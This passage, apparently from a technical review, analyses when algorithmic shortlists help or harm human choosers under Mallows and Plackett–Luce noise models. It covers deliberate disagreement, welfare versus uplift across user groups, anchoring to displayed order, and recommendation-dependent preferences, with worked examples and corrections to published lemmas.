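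| Alice's φ | Finds A alone | ACB beats ABC if B is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 20% of A's value |
| 1 | 66.5% | 42% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 75% |

If B is worth 30, a chooser with φ = 1 should prefer the algorithm that disagrees with her, and a less accurate chooser with φ = 0.5 should prefer the one that agrees. The less accurate chooser has trouble rejecting even C, so she gains less from seeing C instead of B.

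An algorithm that disagrees with Alice can help her even when one that fully agrees would help her more. With φ = 1 for both parties, the ABC algorithm improves on her unaided pick whatever B is worth, while the ACB algorithm does so only if B is worth less than 66.5. When B is worth between 42 and 66.5, the ACB algorithm helps her, but less than the ABC algorithm would.

Lemmas 2 and 3 give conditions for any number of options under the Mallows model, still with only two of them on the shortlist. According to Lemma 2, demoting i below j is certain to harm a chooser with accuracy φ if

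v_1 − v_i ≤ (v_i − v_j) × exp(−φΔ) / (1 − exp(−φΔ))

where v_1 is the value of her favourite and Δ is the number of places between i and j in her ranking. (The printed lemma has Δ as its last factor, but the proof uses the difference in value, v_i − v_j.) The inequality holds when i is nearly as good as the favourite, or when the chooser is so noisy that the fraction on the right becomes large. It is a cautious condition. For the three films at φ = 1, it guarantees harm only if B is worth at least 63, whereas the harm really begins at 42.

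Lemma 3 covers the opposite case, in which some option i′ that the chooser ranks above i is far more valuable than i. The swap is supposed to help if

v_i′ / v_i ≥ [ Σ ψ(i, j, r) ] / [ Σ ψ(i, j, r) × exp(−φ(j − r + 1)) ] × 1 / (1 − exp(−φ(j − i + 1)))

The first sum runs over all options r except i and j, and the second only over i′ and the options above it. In one version of the paper, both terms of ψ use the same shortlist, which would make ψ zero. The conference version and the paper's Lemma 5 have the definition used here.

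In Song and colleagues' example, four options are worth 100, 2, 1 and 1. The algorithm shows two of the top three in its true ranking, and it shows the top two more often than either other pair. The chooser has φ = 1. Swapping the second and third options in the algorithm's ranking satisfies the condition, because the ratio of values is 50, which exceeds the right-hand side of at most 31.8. By the exact expression, the chooser loses 26.4 in expected value when the favourite is shown with the second option, but only 15.4 when it is shown with the third, so the swap helps.

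But this example compares only the two algorithms, and the chooser may do better without either. The paper does not specify the probabilities of the three shortlists. If each algorithm shows its top two half the time and each other pair a quarter of the time, the chooser's expected value is 58.4 with the agreeing algorithm, 61.1 with the disagreeing one and 65.0 alone. Both algorithms exclude her favourite a quarter of the time, and the easier comparison when it is included does not make up for that loss.

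The inequality in Lemma 3 is also unreliable for very noisy choosers. Suppose three options are worth 10, 1 and 0, and the chooser's φ is 0.1. The ratio of values is 10 and the right-hand side is 7.4, so the lemma predicts that demoting the second option helps. But the exact expression shows that the swap harms her, because the second option as a rival reduces the expected value of her choice by 4.28, while the third reduces it by 4.58. The proof overstates how much more easily such a chooser rejects a weaker option. With three options, the condition can fail in this way when φ is below about 0.42. Song and colleagues' verbal summary is safer because it requires a chooser with non-trivial accuracy, a clear gap in rank between the swapped options, and another option worth much more than both.

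### When confusion depends on value

Under the Plackett–Luce model, Alice picks a rival that is worse than her favourite by x with probability 1 / (exp(x/β) + 1), so the rival's cost is

x / (exp(x/β) + 1)

With β = 1, the expected loss from a rival is 0.05 if it is 0.1 worse, 0.27 if it is 1 worse, and 0.03 if it is 5 worse. The expected loss peaks at a gap of about 1.28β, which explains the threshold in Lemma 4. Under that lemma, demoting i below j always harms the chooser if the gap between her favourite and j is at most 1.27β. Within that range, weaker rivals cause a larger expected loss because the loss from each mistake grows faster than the chance of a mistake falls.

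Lemma 5 gives a sufficient condition for a disagreement to help, which again requires some option to be much more valuable than i. With three options, A must be worth at least 2 / (1 − exp(−(v_B − v_C)/β)) times as much as B, which is always more than twice as much. Neither lemma covers the films with values 3, 2 and 1 from the earlier sections. With β = 1 for both parties, replacing the ABC algorithm with the ACB algorithm raises the chance that Alice picks A from 72.9% to 79.7%. Her expected value rises only from 2.69 to 2.70, because she also ends up with C more often.

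If B and C are equally worthless, the right-hand side of Lemma 5 becomes infinite and the swap has no effect, because a Plackett–Luce chooser confuses A with B as often as with C when B and C have the same value. The gain of 4.8 points in top-item recovery therefore depends on a feature of the Mallows model, in which Alice finds C easier to reject than B even though neither is worth anything to her. This can be realistic, since a wrong diagnosis with the same symptoms as the right one is harder to reject than a wrong diagnosis with different symptoms. But to use the theorem, a designer has to know which options people confuse, and it may not be possible to tell this from the options' values alone.

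Song and colleagues also simulated four options, A to D, with a shortlist of two and φ = 0.5 for both parties. They made the values fall by a constant factor from each option to the next and varied that factor. When the options were almost equally valuable, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. When the differences were moderate, the agreeing algorithm was best. All five of the other rankings that put A first overtook it only when the differences were large, and the ranking A, D, C, B then did best.

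Under the Mallows model, if only A has value, the chooser finds it 45.5% of the time alone, 49.1% with the agreeing algorithm and 52.5% with the ADCB algorithm. If the other options also have value, ADCB keeps its lead only when each option is worth no more than about a quarter of the one above it. Values may fall that steeply in a search for the one correct diagnosis, but for most people a second-favourite film is worth more than a quarter of the favourite. In the Plackett–Luce version of the simulation, ADCB's gain over the agreeing algorithm was below about 0.01 in expected value, compared with about 0.03 under the Mallows model. The gain vanished when the differences in value were very large, because the chooser and the algorithm then almost never made a mistake about A.

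For ten options, Song and colleagues compared an algorithm that agrees with the chooser throughout and one that reverses her order for the bottom five. They varied the accuracy of the chooser and of the algorithms between 0 and 1. Depending on the accuracy levels, both algorithms improved on her unaided pick, neither did, only the agreeing one did, or only the half-reversed one did. The paper does not state the ten values or the length of the shortlist, but the bottom five options cannot all have had the same value. If they had, Theorem 1 implies that the half-reversed algorithm would have been at least as good as the agreeing one at every accuracy level.

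### A chooser who errs and a designer who knows

A chooser who never errs gains nothing when the other film on the shortlist is weak. With an algorithm at φ = 1, she would pick A 91.0% of the time from either the ABC or the ACB shortlists, and 100% of the time without a shortlist. Someone who guesses gains nothing either, because she picks A from half the shortlists that contain it, whatever the other film is. The advantage of ACB over ABC is 0.7 percentage points for a chooser at φ = 0.1, 4.8 at φ = 1 and 1.8 at φ = 3. The chooser at φ = 3 is right 95.0% of the time alone, and even the ACB algorithm would reduce this to 89.5%.

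The condition on the designer's knowledge is harder to meet. Suppose a designer believes that Alice's order is A, B, C, but it may really be B, A, C. If the belief is right, building the ACB algorithm instead of the ABC algorithm raises her chance of getting her favourite by 4.8 percentage points. If it is wrong, ACB is the worst possible ranking for her, because it puts her favourite last and her second choice first. She then gets her favourite 25.5% of the time, compared with 56.2% with the ABC algorithm. The designer would have to be at least 87% sure that Alice prefers A to B for the deliberate disagreement to help her on average. B is the option Alice most often confuses with A, so her past choices are likely to leave some doubt about which she prefers.

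Song and colleagues suggest that designers should perhaps not always personalise, and that users might sometimes seek out less personalised tools. Their theorems only partly support this, because less personalisation produces disagreements of every kind, including those that drop the user's favourite from the shortlist. If the algorithm's true ranking were equally likely to be any of the six orders, Alice would pick A 52.5% of the time, compared with 66.5% when she chooses alone. Only particular disagreements help her, and finding them takes more information about her than an ordinary personalised ranking does, because the designer has to know both what she likes and what she mistakes for it.

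A designer who does not know the right answer can still use information about which answers an expert tends to confuse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) considers an expert who must choose from a set of answers that an algorithm selects. In the paper's example, the algorithm has only the probabilities that answers 1, 2 and 3 are correct, which are 40%, 35% and 25%. When answer 1 is correct, the expert picks at random from the set. When 2 or 3 is correct, the expert never confuses these two, but picks answer 1 by mistake 40% of the time if all three are available.

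With all three answers in the set, the expert is right 49% of the time. The best set contains only answers 2 and 3 and raises this to 60%. Without answer 1, the likeliest, the expert is always wrong when it is correct. But the expert would have missed it two times in three even with the full set, so this lowers accuracy by only 13 points. When answer 2 or 3 is correct, the expert can no longer choose answer 1 by mistake, which adds 24 points. A method that fills the set in order of probability always includes answer 1, so the best set it can produce is the full one.

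The example is consistent with Theorem 1, in which moving the favourite down always harms, because the theorem applies to a known favourite. Here answer 1 is only the best guess, and a bad one to offer to this expert. De Toni and colleagues use the expert's unaided answers to estimate which answers the expert confuses with which. They proved that no efficient method can find the best set in every case, or even come close to it, unless P = NP, an unproved equality that most computer science researchers expect to be false. They instead build each set by repeatedly adding the answer that most improves the expert's estimated accuracy. By that estimate, these sets are never worse than sets filled in order of probability.

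### Why not show only the favourite?

If a designer knows that Alice wants A, the best shortlist in the model contains only A. Without noise, she gets A every time from that list and 84.4% of the time from a list of A and C. In the model, adding even a weak rival only gives her a chance to make a mistake. Song and colleagues prove more generally that removing an option nobody wants can only help. Their Theorem 2 therefore concerns the narrower question of which ranking is best when the list length is fixed at two or more.

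Noise in the algorithm's ranking is one reason to show a second film. At φ = 1, the algorithm ranks A first only 66.5% of the time, so showing Alice just its first choice would be no better than letting her choose alone. With the ACB shortlist of two, she picks A 74.0% of the time. The advantage of the second film shrinks as the algorithm improves. With Alice at φ = 1, the ACB shortlist beats the algorithm's first choice until that choice is right 79.5% of the time, whereas the limit for the ABC shortlist was 70.4%. Pairing A with a weak rival therefore makes it worth leaving the final choice to Alice over a wider range of algorithm accuracy. A service whose users have different favourites has another reason to show a longer list, since one film cannot suit them all.

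People may also react badly to a list of one. In the model, Alice must pick something, but a real customer can leave. *Single-Option Aversion* (Mochon, 2013) reports laboratory studies in which consumers who saw only one option became more inclined to keep searching, so they could choose a product more often when it appeared beside competitors. A press release on the research, *Why are consumers less likely to buy a product* (2013), gives the example of a shopper who would buy a Sony DVD player if the shop also offered another model, but not if the Sony were the only one. The information that the extra options provided did not seem to explain the effect, which lasted beyond the first set of options. The mere presence of a weak rival could therefore be useful.

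An obviously weak rival may have the opposite effect. The UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which nearly 500 people compared two investment firms for their retirement savings. One firm offered two plans with a sensible trade-off between annual fees and transaction costs, and the other added a third plan that was clearly inferior. Participants trusted the second firm less and thought it less fair. In another experiment, adding a sensible compromise as the third option did not reduce trust, so the problem seems to have been the extra option's poor quality rather than the number of options. These experiments tested sellers' offers rather than an algorithm's shortlists, but a film service that pads its list with films nobody would want might lose its users' trust in the same way.

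In the Mallows and Plackett–Luce models, Alice's chance of ranking A above B doesn't depend on what else is on the list, but psychologists have found that other options can affect such choices. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* describes two opposite patterns in earlier experiments. In some, people chose the better of two good options more often when the third, worst option was more valuable, and in others they did so less often. If the first pattern holds, a very weak third film would make it harder for Alice to tell A from B. If the second holds, the weak film would help her more than the models predict.

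## Theory for many people: one ranking, different or unknown tastes

A film service that knew exactly what Alice wanted could show her only that film. But some services give the same list to many people with different favourites. Song and colleagues studied which ranking such a service should use, and found that the list with the highest average value can leave some people worse off than if they had chosen alone.

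Their first measure, total welfare, weights each group's expected value by its share of the population:

W = Σ p_i × E[value of group i's pick]

Here p_i is the share of people in group i. The second measure is uplift, which requires a gain for every group, however small.

Song and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two groups that make up 99% and 1% of the population and have completely different preferences. They give no values, so this example assumes some for three films, A, B and C. Alice's group, the 99%, has the true ranking A, B, C, and Bob's group has the ranking C, B, A. Everyone has accuracy φ = 1 and values a first choice at 100, a second at 60 and a third at 0. The algorithm makes no errors and shows two films.

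| Films shown | Alice's group | Bob's group | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three (unaided) | 81.2 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| A and B | 89.2 | 43.9 | 88.8 |
| A and C | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| B and C | 43.9 | 89.2 | 44.3 |

Showing A and B gives the highest total welfare, but members of Bob's group lose almost half of what they would get alone. Showing A and C achieves uplift but lowers total welfare by 4.4 points. A designer who cared only about total welfare would switch to A and C if Bob's group made up more than about 11% of users.

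The harm to Bob's group depends on Alice's group valuing its second choice. If people valued only their favourites, A and C would be the better list for Alice's group too, because C is the film its members least often confuse with A. The list would then include Bob's favourite even if it were chosen only for Alice's group.

### Why the best list has no noise and is hard to find

Song and colleagues prove in the first half of their Theorem 3 that an algorithm that always shows the single best shortlist does at least as well as any noisy one. A noisy algorithm shows different shortlists on different occasions, so its total welfare is an average of the welfare each list produces, and that average cannot exceed the welfare from the best list.

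This holds only if the designer can choose the ranking. If the ranking is fixed and only 1% of people want its top two films, a noiseless algorithm that shows two films shows the other 99% nothing they want. Noise would then raise total welfare by sometimes putting other films on the list.

The second half of the theorem is that finding the best list is NP-hard, even when only favourites have value, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. The problem is hard because one group's favourite can distract another group. In the proof, each group has a different favourite and ranks certain other groups' favourites just below it, and its members can barely tell these from their own. The ideal list contains k favourites, chosen so that no group whose favourite is listed confuses it with another item on the list. Finding such a list is as hard as finding k guests at a large party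 who are all strangers to each other, a standard hard problem known as Independent Set.

Practical cases of hard problems like this are often manageable. Song and colleagues rewrote the search as an integer program, for which good general-purpose software exists. With 20 options and 720 groups, the slowest case took 170 seconds.

### Restoring uplift with a little randomness

When the shortlist is too short to hold every group's favourite, a noiseless algorithm always leaves out some people's favourite. Lemma 7 shows that a noisy algorithm can then achieve uplift where a more accurate one fails. The proof uses a shortlist of two and three groups of people, whose favourites are A, B and C. Each person values only their favourite and is so inaccurate that their choice is almost a guess.

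Someone who guesses among 20 films without the algorithm picks her favourite 5% of the time. If the algorithm shows her two films and one is her favourite, she picks it half the time. The table gives each group's success rate for an algorithm with the true ranking A, B, C and then the other films. The average assumes that the groups are equally large.

| Algorithm | Favourite is A | Favourite is B | Favourite is C | Average |
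|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| No noise | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| φ = 2.2 | 49.4% | 44.5% | 5.4% | 33.1% |
| φ = 0.69 | 37.5% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 27.3% |

The last row uses the noise level from the proof. Much less noise is enough here, because at φ = 2.2 film C reaches the shortlist 10.8% of the time, and that already makes the third group slightly better off than guessing. It lowers the average by only 0.2 points. (The proof uses a rough lower bound of 1/16 for the third group's success rate, which beats guessing only if there are more than 16 options. The exact probabilities give uplift with as few as six.)

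Song and colleagues expect small amounts of noise to bring large gains in uplift in many cases, because an extra option greatly helps the people who want it and the others can easily ignore it. But people who can easily ignore a bad option are also fairly accurate without help, which makes uplift harder to achieve. For Alice's and Bob's groups, the shortlist would have to be A and C instead of A and B at least 92% of the time before Bob's group did better than it does without help.

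If three groups with different favourites share two places, at least one group sees its favourite at most two-thirds of the time. With g groups and k places, the limit is k/g. If everyone finds their favourite more often than this on their own, no ranking, with or without noise, can achieve uplift. Randomness therefore helps most where people are poor at finding what they want, as they may be in a very large catalogue.

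### Showing every group's favourite

If every group's favourite fits on the shortlist, the designer doesn't need randomness. When only favourites have value, always showing every group's favourite and nothing else achieves uplift, provided this leaves out at least one option (Lemma 8). Each person still sees her favourite and has fewer other options to confuse it with.

The rule also gives the highest total welfare of any noiseless algorithm that achieves uplift, but dropping the uplift requirement can raise welfare further. In the 99-to-1 case where people value only their favourite, the rule shows A and C, and both groups find their favourite 84.4% of the time, up from 66.5% when they choose alone. If the list showed only A, Alice's group would always find its favourite and Bob's group never would, so the overall rate would be 99%. When the designer can choose the length of the list, protecting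 Bob's group therefore lowers the overall rate by 14.6 percentage points.

Outside such special cases, even finding out whether uplift is possible is NP-hard. Checking one proposed ranking and noise level is much easier. If the list is short, a computer can go through every possible shortlist and calculate what each group gains.

### Menus for 5,000 sushi rankings

To see how these goals conflict when tastes vary as they do among real people, Song and colleagues used the sushi survey described earlier, again with five kinds and a menu of three. They simulated the people's errors with Mallows noise. The survey did not record values, so they gave each person's favourite 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0.

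The study compared three noiseless menus. One maximised total welfare, one came from the most common ranking, and one maximised the number of people who did better than they would alone. The last goal is looser than uplift, which requires everyone to do better. Tastes varied so much that only 126 people, about 2.5% of the sample, had the most common ranking. The 33 most common of the 120 possible rankings were needed to cover half the sample.

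The menu with the highest total welfare helped substantially fewer people than the other two at most levels of accuracy. The menu from the most common ranking did fairly well on both total welfare and the number of people helped. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, all three menus helped fewer people as people became more accurate.

The two extremes explain that decline. Someone who guesses gets 2 points on average from the five kinds, so she does better with any menu whose three kinds average more than 2 points for her. Someone who never makes a mistake already gets 4 points on her own, and no menu can give her more.

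The comparison also depends on the equal steps between values. With these steps, a second choice is worth three-quarters of a favourite, so someone whose favourite is missing from the menu may lose little. If people valued only their favourite, she would lose everything, and the three menus might compare differently.

A separate simulation measured how much total welfare a designer loses by requiring uplift. It had six options, worth 1, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0 in each person's order of preference, and people disagreed only about the order of the top three. The largest loss occurred when people had accuracy φ = 1 and about 90% of them shared the same ranking. The best achievable welfare was 0.989 without the uplift requirement and 0.954 with it, a fall of 3.5%. This average loss is small, but the chosen option values help keep it small because everyone has two equally good favourites.

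### One person whose tastes are unknown

The same mathematics applies to a single new user. If the service assigns a 99% chance to her having Alice's tastes and a 1% chance to her having Bob's, her expected value from a list is the total welfare in the first table. Uplift then guarantees that the list will help her whichever tastes she has.

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) argues that uncertainty about tastes is a reason to vary the list. In its model, a user likes exactly one type of item, and the service knows only the probability that she likes each type. How varied the list should be depends on how many of the items she can use.

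For example, a viewer might have a 70% chance of liking only horror and a 30% chance of liking only comedy, and an 80% chance of enjoying each film of the type she likes. A list of two horror films has a 67% chance of including at least one she enjoys, compared with 80% for a list with one film of each type. The mixed list is therefore better if she watches only one film. If she watches both, she enjoys 1.12 films on average from the horror list and only 0.8 from the mixed list. A service that adds up the value of everything on its list will therefore choose too little variety for someone who picks one item.

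A service that doesn't know a user's tastes can also ask about them. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies a tool that produces a single output, such as an email or a travel plan, so the user can't correct a wrong guess by choosing from a shortlist. The user has a yes-or-no preference on each of n features. People belong to one of two clusters with opposite typical answers, and each person departs from their cluster's answer on any feature with probability p. The tool asks about k features and guesses the rest. If B guesses are wrong, the user's utility is n − k − B, so each question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does.

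With ten features, a 90% majority and p = 10%, the tool does best on average by asking nothing. It then gives everyone the majority's typical output without identifying who is in the minority. This output is worth 9 to an average member of the majority and 1 to an average member of the minority. One question would be wasted, because an answer typical of the minority would be equally likely to come from either group, so the tool would have no reason to change its guesses. Two questions would raise the minority's average utility from 1 to 6.0 but lower the majority's from 9 to 7.1.

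Park and colleagues then used people's full rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Their simulated tool had to work out which two kinds each person liked best, and each question reduced utility by 0.3 of the value of a correct guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. As more weight went to the people who did worst, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. In the theoretical model, where each question reduces utility by more, extreme aversion to inequality eventually brings the best number back to zero.

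### Stating preferences or searching a longer list

A shortlist is another way to deal with unknown tastes, because a user can say less about what they want and look through more options instead. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models this choice. It represents a user's ideal product as a point on a sphere in d dimensions, one per feature, and assumes that every point on the sphere is an available product. A product's value is its alignment with the ideal, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an unrelated product.

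The user first sends a message that describes her ideal imprecisely. An AI assistant then shows her n products, and she takes the best. Her expected payoff is

E[alignment of the best product] − λ_s × log n − λ_c × (information in the message)

where λ_s and λ_c set the costs of searching and communicating. Unlike Alice, this user never picks the wrong product from the list. A longer list takes more effort but cannot mislead her.

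The assistant can choose the products in two ways. In posterior sampling, it draws each product at random from its belief about the user's ideal. Dong and colleagues regard this method as the natural default for generative AI. In tilted sampling, the assistant moves all the products towards the user's message by an amount chosen to suit the message's precision and the length of the list.

The difference is clearest for a single recommendation. If the message has an alignment of 0.8 with the user's ideal, the best product is the one that matches the message, and it is worth 0.8 to her. When there are many features, a product drawn by posterior sampling also has an alignment of about 0.8 with the message, but it differs from the message in a direction unrelated to the way her ideal does. Its alignment with her ideal is therefore only about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

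Dong and colleagues solve the model for a very large number of features, using the scaled costs c_s = dλ_s and c_c = dλ_c. The best policy depends on how these two costs compare.

| Scaled costs | Posterior sampling | Tilted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Communication far cheaper than search | Partial message and several products | Message and one product |
| Communication slightly cheaper | No message, search only | Message and one product |
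| Search cheaper | No message, search only | No message, search only |

Tilted sampling removes the mixed policy because it makes the two kinds of effort interchangeable. Let s be the information in the message and α the logarithm of the list length, each divided by the number of features. With the best tilt, the alignment of the chosen product is

√(1 − exp(−2(s + α)))

and the total cost is c_c × s + c_s × α. Only the sum s + α affects the match, so the user should get all of it from whichever source is cheaper. Posterior sampling wastes part of the message, as the 0.64 shows, and showing several products makes up for some of that waste. It also explains why users should stop sending messages under posterior sampling even when communication is still slightly cheaper.

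With a realistic number of features, posterior sampling has a third regime, in which the user sends a message and sees one product. Going from one product to two adds a fixed search cost of λ_s × log 2, so if communicating is easy enough, a second product is not worth adding. Dong and colleagues give the example of a long research report, where reading two versions would take too much effort.

They also consider cases where some features are easier to describe than others. The user should then state her preferences on the easy ones, and the assistant should offer options that vary on the hard ones. Someone buying headphones might state her budget and compare several designs.

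In the model, the best list length is exp(αd), rounded down, where d is the number of features. Dong and colleagues say that for 15 features and plausible costs, α is 0.15 and the best list has 15 products. But exp(0.15 × 15) is about 9.5, so their formula gives nine. A list of 15 would need α to be about 0.18, so rounding does not explain the difference.

Nine products is still a realistic list, but the length grows quickly with the number of features. At the same α, the list would need 90 products for 30 features and about 1,800 for 50. This is partly because the search cost is logarithmic, so going from 100 products to 200 is no more tiring than going from one to two. If each product took the same time to examine, long lists would be far less attractive.

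The model also assumes that the assistant has the same objective as the user. A shop might prefer her to see more products, or answer more questions, than is best for her. In *How Much Should a Conversational Recommender System Converse?*, Kumar, Manshadi and Tumu study how a platform's own objective affects the amount of questioning.

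## Theory in which the displayed order matters: anchoring and inference

The last three sections assumed that the chooser treats the shortlist as an unordered set. But most interfaces put the algorithm's first choice at the top, and a doctor who reads "A, then B" may start to rank A above B herself. She may rely on the order instead of what she already knows, or be afraid to disagree with it. The order may also contain useful information, in which case she would be wrong to ignore it.

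### A chooser who starts from the algorithm's order

Donahue and colleagues model anchoring with a weight w between 0 and 1. The probability that the doctor arrives at a ranking π is proportional to

exp(−φ × [(1 − w) × d(true order, π) + w × d(algorithm's order, π)])

where d counts the pairs that two rankings order differently. At w = 0 she is the unanchored doctor of the earlier sections. At w = 1 her rankings scatter around the algorithm's order, and the true order affects them only through the algorithm.

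According to the paper's Theorem 2, a fully anchored chooser and an algorithm together find the best option less often than the algorithm alone. This is true for any shortlist of two or more options, however accurate the chooser or the algorithm is.

Take the three diagnoses again, with φ = 1 for both and two diagnoses shown. The algorithm ranks A first 66.5% of the time and second 24.5% of the time. Whichever two diagnoses appear, the anchored doctor prefers the upper one with probability 73.1%. She therefore picks A with probability

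0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.269 = 0.552

The anchored doctor is correct less often than either party alone (66.5%) or the unanchored doctor (69.3%). The anchored doctor corrects the algorithm's first choice in 6.6% of cases and abandons a correct first choice in 17.9%.

The proof pairs good and bad events in the same way as the theorem for unanchored choosers. Swapping the best option with the one the algorithm wrongly put first makes the algorithm's ranking more likely. The swap does not change the probability of the doctor's ranking, because the two options also trade places in the order she is anchored to. Every bad event is therefore more likely than the good event it is paired with.

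A shorter argument gives the same result. A fully anchored doctor picks the first displayed place, the second and so on with fixed probabilities, whatever options are in them. Her success rate is the average chance that the best option is in each place, weighted by these probabilities. The best option is most likely to be in the first place, so any probability of picking another place lowers her success rate.

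At w = 1, the doctor's φ measures only how faithfully she copies the algorithm, and no longer her medical judgement. If she copied it perfectly, she would match its 66.5%. The harm arises because she discards her own knowledge and then copies carelessly.

The theorem compares the pair with the algorithm alone. A weak chooser may still do better when anchored by the algorithm's ranking than when choosing alone. With three options and two shown, she does better exactly when the algorithm's φ is more than twice hers.

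### Partial anchoring and the length of the list

Few people would ignore everything they know, so values of w below 1 are more realistic. For these values, the table gives the chance that the doctor picks A in the three-diagnosis case, again with φ = 1 for both parties.

| Anchoring weight w | One diagnosis shown | Two shown | All three shown in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 66.5% |
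| 0.25 | 66.5% | 66.1% | 62.9% |
| 0.5 | 66.5% | 62.4% | 58.6% |
| 0.75 | 66.5% | 58.6% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 55.2% | 51.1% |

Once w exceeds about 0.22, a shortlist of two no longer offers a gain, and the best list contains only the algorithm's first choice. Each added option gives the doctor another chance to reject the one most likely to be right, and anchoring has weakened the independent knowledge that made rejecting it worthwhile.

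Donahue and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five options and equally accurate parties, using the five weights in the table with every list length. Complementarity occurred only when the anchoring was weak or the list was short. Results were similar in a random utility version, in which an option's displayed position shifts its perceived value towards the value of the option that belongs there.

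These figures are pessimistic partly because of how the formula combines the true order with the displayed one. Suppose w = 0.5. If the algorithm wrongly shows B above A, the two orders cancel out and the doctor picks A over B 50% of the time. If the algorithm gives the full order correctly, she picks A over B 73.1% of the time, the same as without anchoring. Because the weights w and 1 − w add up to one, agreement between her evidence and the algorithm's never makes her more accurate, whereas a real doctor might rightly become surer of A after seeing it at the top.

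Shuffling the shortlist helps only if the doctor then stops relying on the order. If she stayed fully anchored to a shuffled list of two, she would be right 45.5% of the time, less often than with the algorithm's own order.

### A recommendation that is costly to override

A doctor can also follow an algorithm too closely even when she judges the evidence correctly. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default, where overriding it lowers the chooser's utility. The chooser has only two options and neither is left off the list, so the recommendation affects her choice only through her preferences.

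Suppose a doctor must decide whether to order a test. An unnecessary test costs c_I and a missed illness costs c_II. Without advice, she skips the test if she puts the probability of illness at or below

c_I / (c_I + c_II)

If the algorithm recommends the test and she skips it, a missed illness brings an extra personal loss, Δ_II. She might face an audit or a malpractice suit, for example. Her threshold for skipping a recommended test falls to

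c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

With both ordinary costs at 1 and Δ_II at 2, it falls from 50% to 25%. A second term, Δ_I, applies in the same way when she orders a test against advice and the patient is healthy. Even without outside pressure, loss aversion would produce both terms if she compared her results with what the recommended action would have achieved.

The recommendation therefore improves her estimate of the risk, which helps patients, but it also moves the threshold she applies to that estimate, which harms them.

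McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with a simple case. The doctor and the algorithm each see one number, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the patient is ill if the two add up to at least 1. The table gives error rates for equal ordinary costs. In the right-hand column, Δ_II is so large that the doctor never skips a recommended test.

| Advice | Errors with no extra loss | Errors if she never skips a recommended test |
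|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| "Test" above 1/2, otherwise "skip" | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| "Test" or "skip", with the best cut-off | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| "Test", "skip" or no recommendation, with the best cut-offs | 8.3% | 10.0% |

Fear of overriding the algorithm removes half of the benefit in the second row. If the doctor were equally afraid to order a test against its advice, that would remove the other half too. The result can be even worse when the doctor knows much more than the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none, because the doctor follows poor advice instead of using her own better knowledge.

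The designer can limit the damage by recommending the test less often. In the example, the best cut-off rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Staying silent in doubtful cases helps more, because the doctor can infer from silence that the risk is middling and has no recommendation to override. Silence lowers the error rate by 6.7 percentage points for the fearful doctor and by 4.2 for the other doctor.

All this assumes that the doctor and the designer agree on the ordinary costs. If they disagree, over-adherence can move decisions towards what the designer wants. A hospital that thinks its doctors test too rarely might welcome that shift, but a patient might not.

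### When the order is worth following

An algorithm's order usually carries information, so it makes sense to defer to it somewhat, to a degree that depends on whether the person or the algorithm is more accurate. As noted earlier, a doctor with φ = 0.5 who uses an algorithm with φ = 1 gains by always accepting its first choice. No other way of combining the two rankings does better if she has no other reason to favour any diagnosis.

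If her φ is also 1, she should pick from the shortlist by her own ranking, which gives 69.3%, the most anyone could achieve with the two rankings. Always taking the top option is therefore the best policy for the weaker doctor but a mistake for the stronger one, even though their behaviour would look identical to an observer.

Looking through a list also takes effort. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) describes someone who spends a fixed amount of effort inspecting each result, then chooses either the best one she has found or an alternative outside the list. She knows the ranking is informative but imperfect, but she does not know how good the page is overall, so each result she inspects changes what she expects from the rest.

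Her best policy is to go down the list in order and stop once the best result she has found is far enough above her estimate of the page's quality. The margin she requires changes as she goes down. She may stop after one result because she trusts the ranking enough to stop whatever she finds, because the result is excellent, or because it is so poor that she gives up on the page. A strong preference for the top result can therefore arise without any bias. This preference also grows as the ranking improves, because a better ranking makes both trust and an excellent first result more likely.

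### An employer with a ranking and one extra fact

A person who knows something the algorithm doesn't has a good reason to depart from its order. In *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) study an employer who can invite only one job candidate. She sees a noisy ranking of the candidates and whether each is free or busy (already employed). A busy candidate is less likely to accept, so the model divides their value to her by γ. But good candidates are more likely to have jobs, so being busy is also a sign of quality.

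In the main version, one star is worth v₁ and all the others are worth a smaller amount, v₂. The star is free with probability p₁ and each of the others with a higher probability, p₂. The employer's preference depends on

R = (v₁/γ − v₂) / (v₁ − v₂/γ) × [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

The first fraction measures how much of the star's advantage remains if the star is busy. The rest measures how strongly being busy indicates that a candidate is the star. The employer looks for a busy candidate if R is above 1 and a free one if R is below 1.

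Let P(j) be the chance that the ranking puts the star in place j. She should search down to the last place j at which P(1)/P(j) is at most R, or at most 1/R if she wants a free candidate. She should take the first candidate of the kind she wants within this window, or the top-ranked candidate if there is none. This rule is optimal when the ordinary candidates are worth nothing to her, and otherwise close to optimal as long as the ranking is reasonably accurate.

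In one of the paper's examples, there are ten candidates, only the star has any value, and γ is 1.5. The star is free about 37% of the time and the others about 80%, which makes R a little over 4. The ranking is 3.7 times as likely to put the star first as fourth, and 6.3 times as likely to put the star first as fifth. The employer should therefore take the first busy candidate among the top four. (The paper's own simulation put the best window at three places.)

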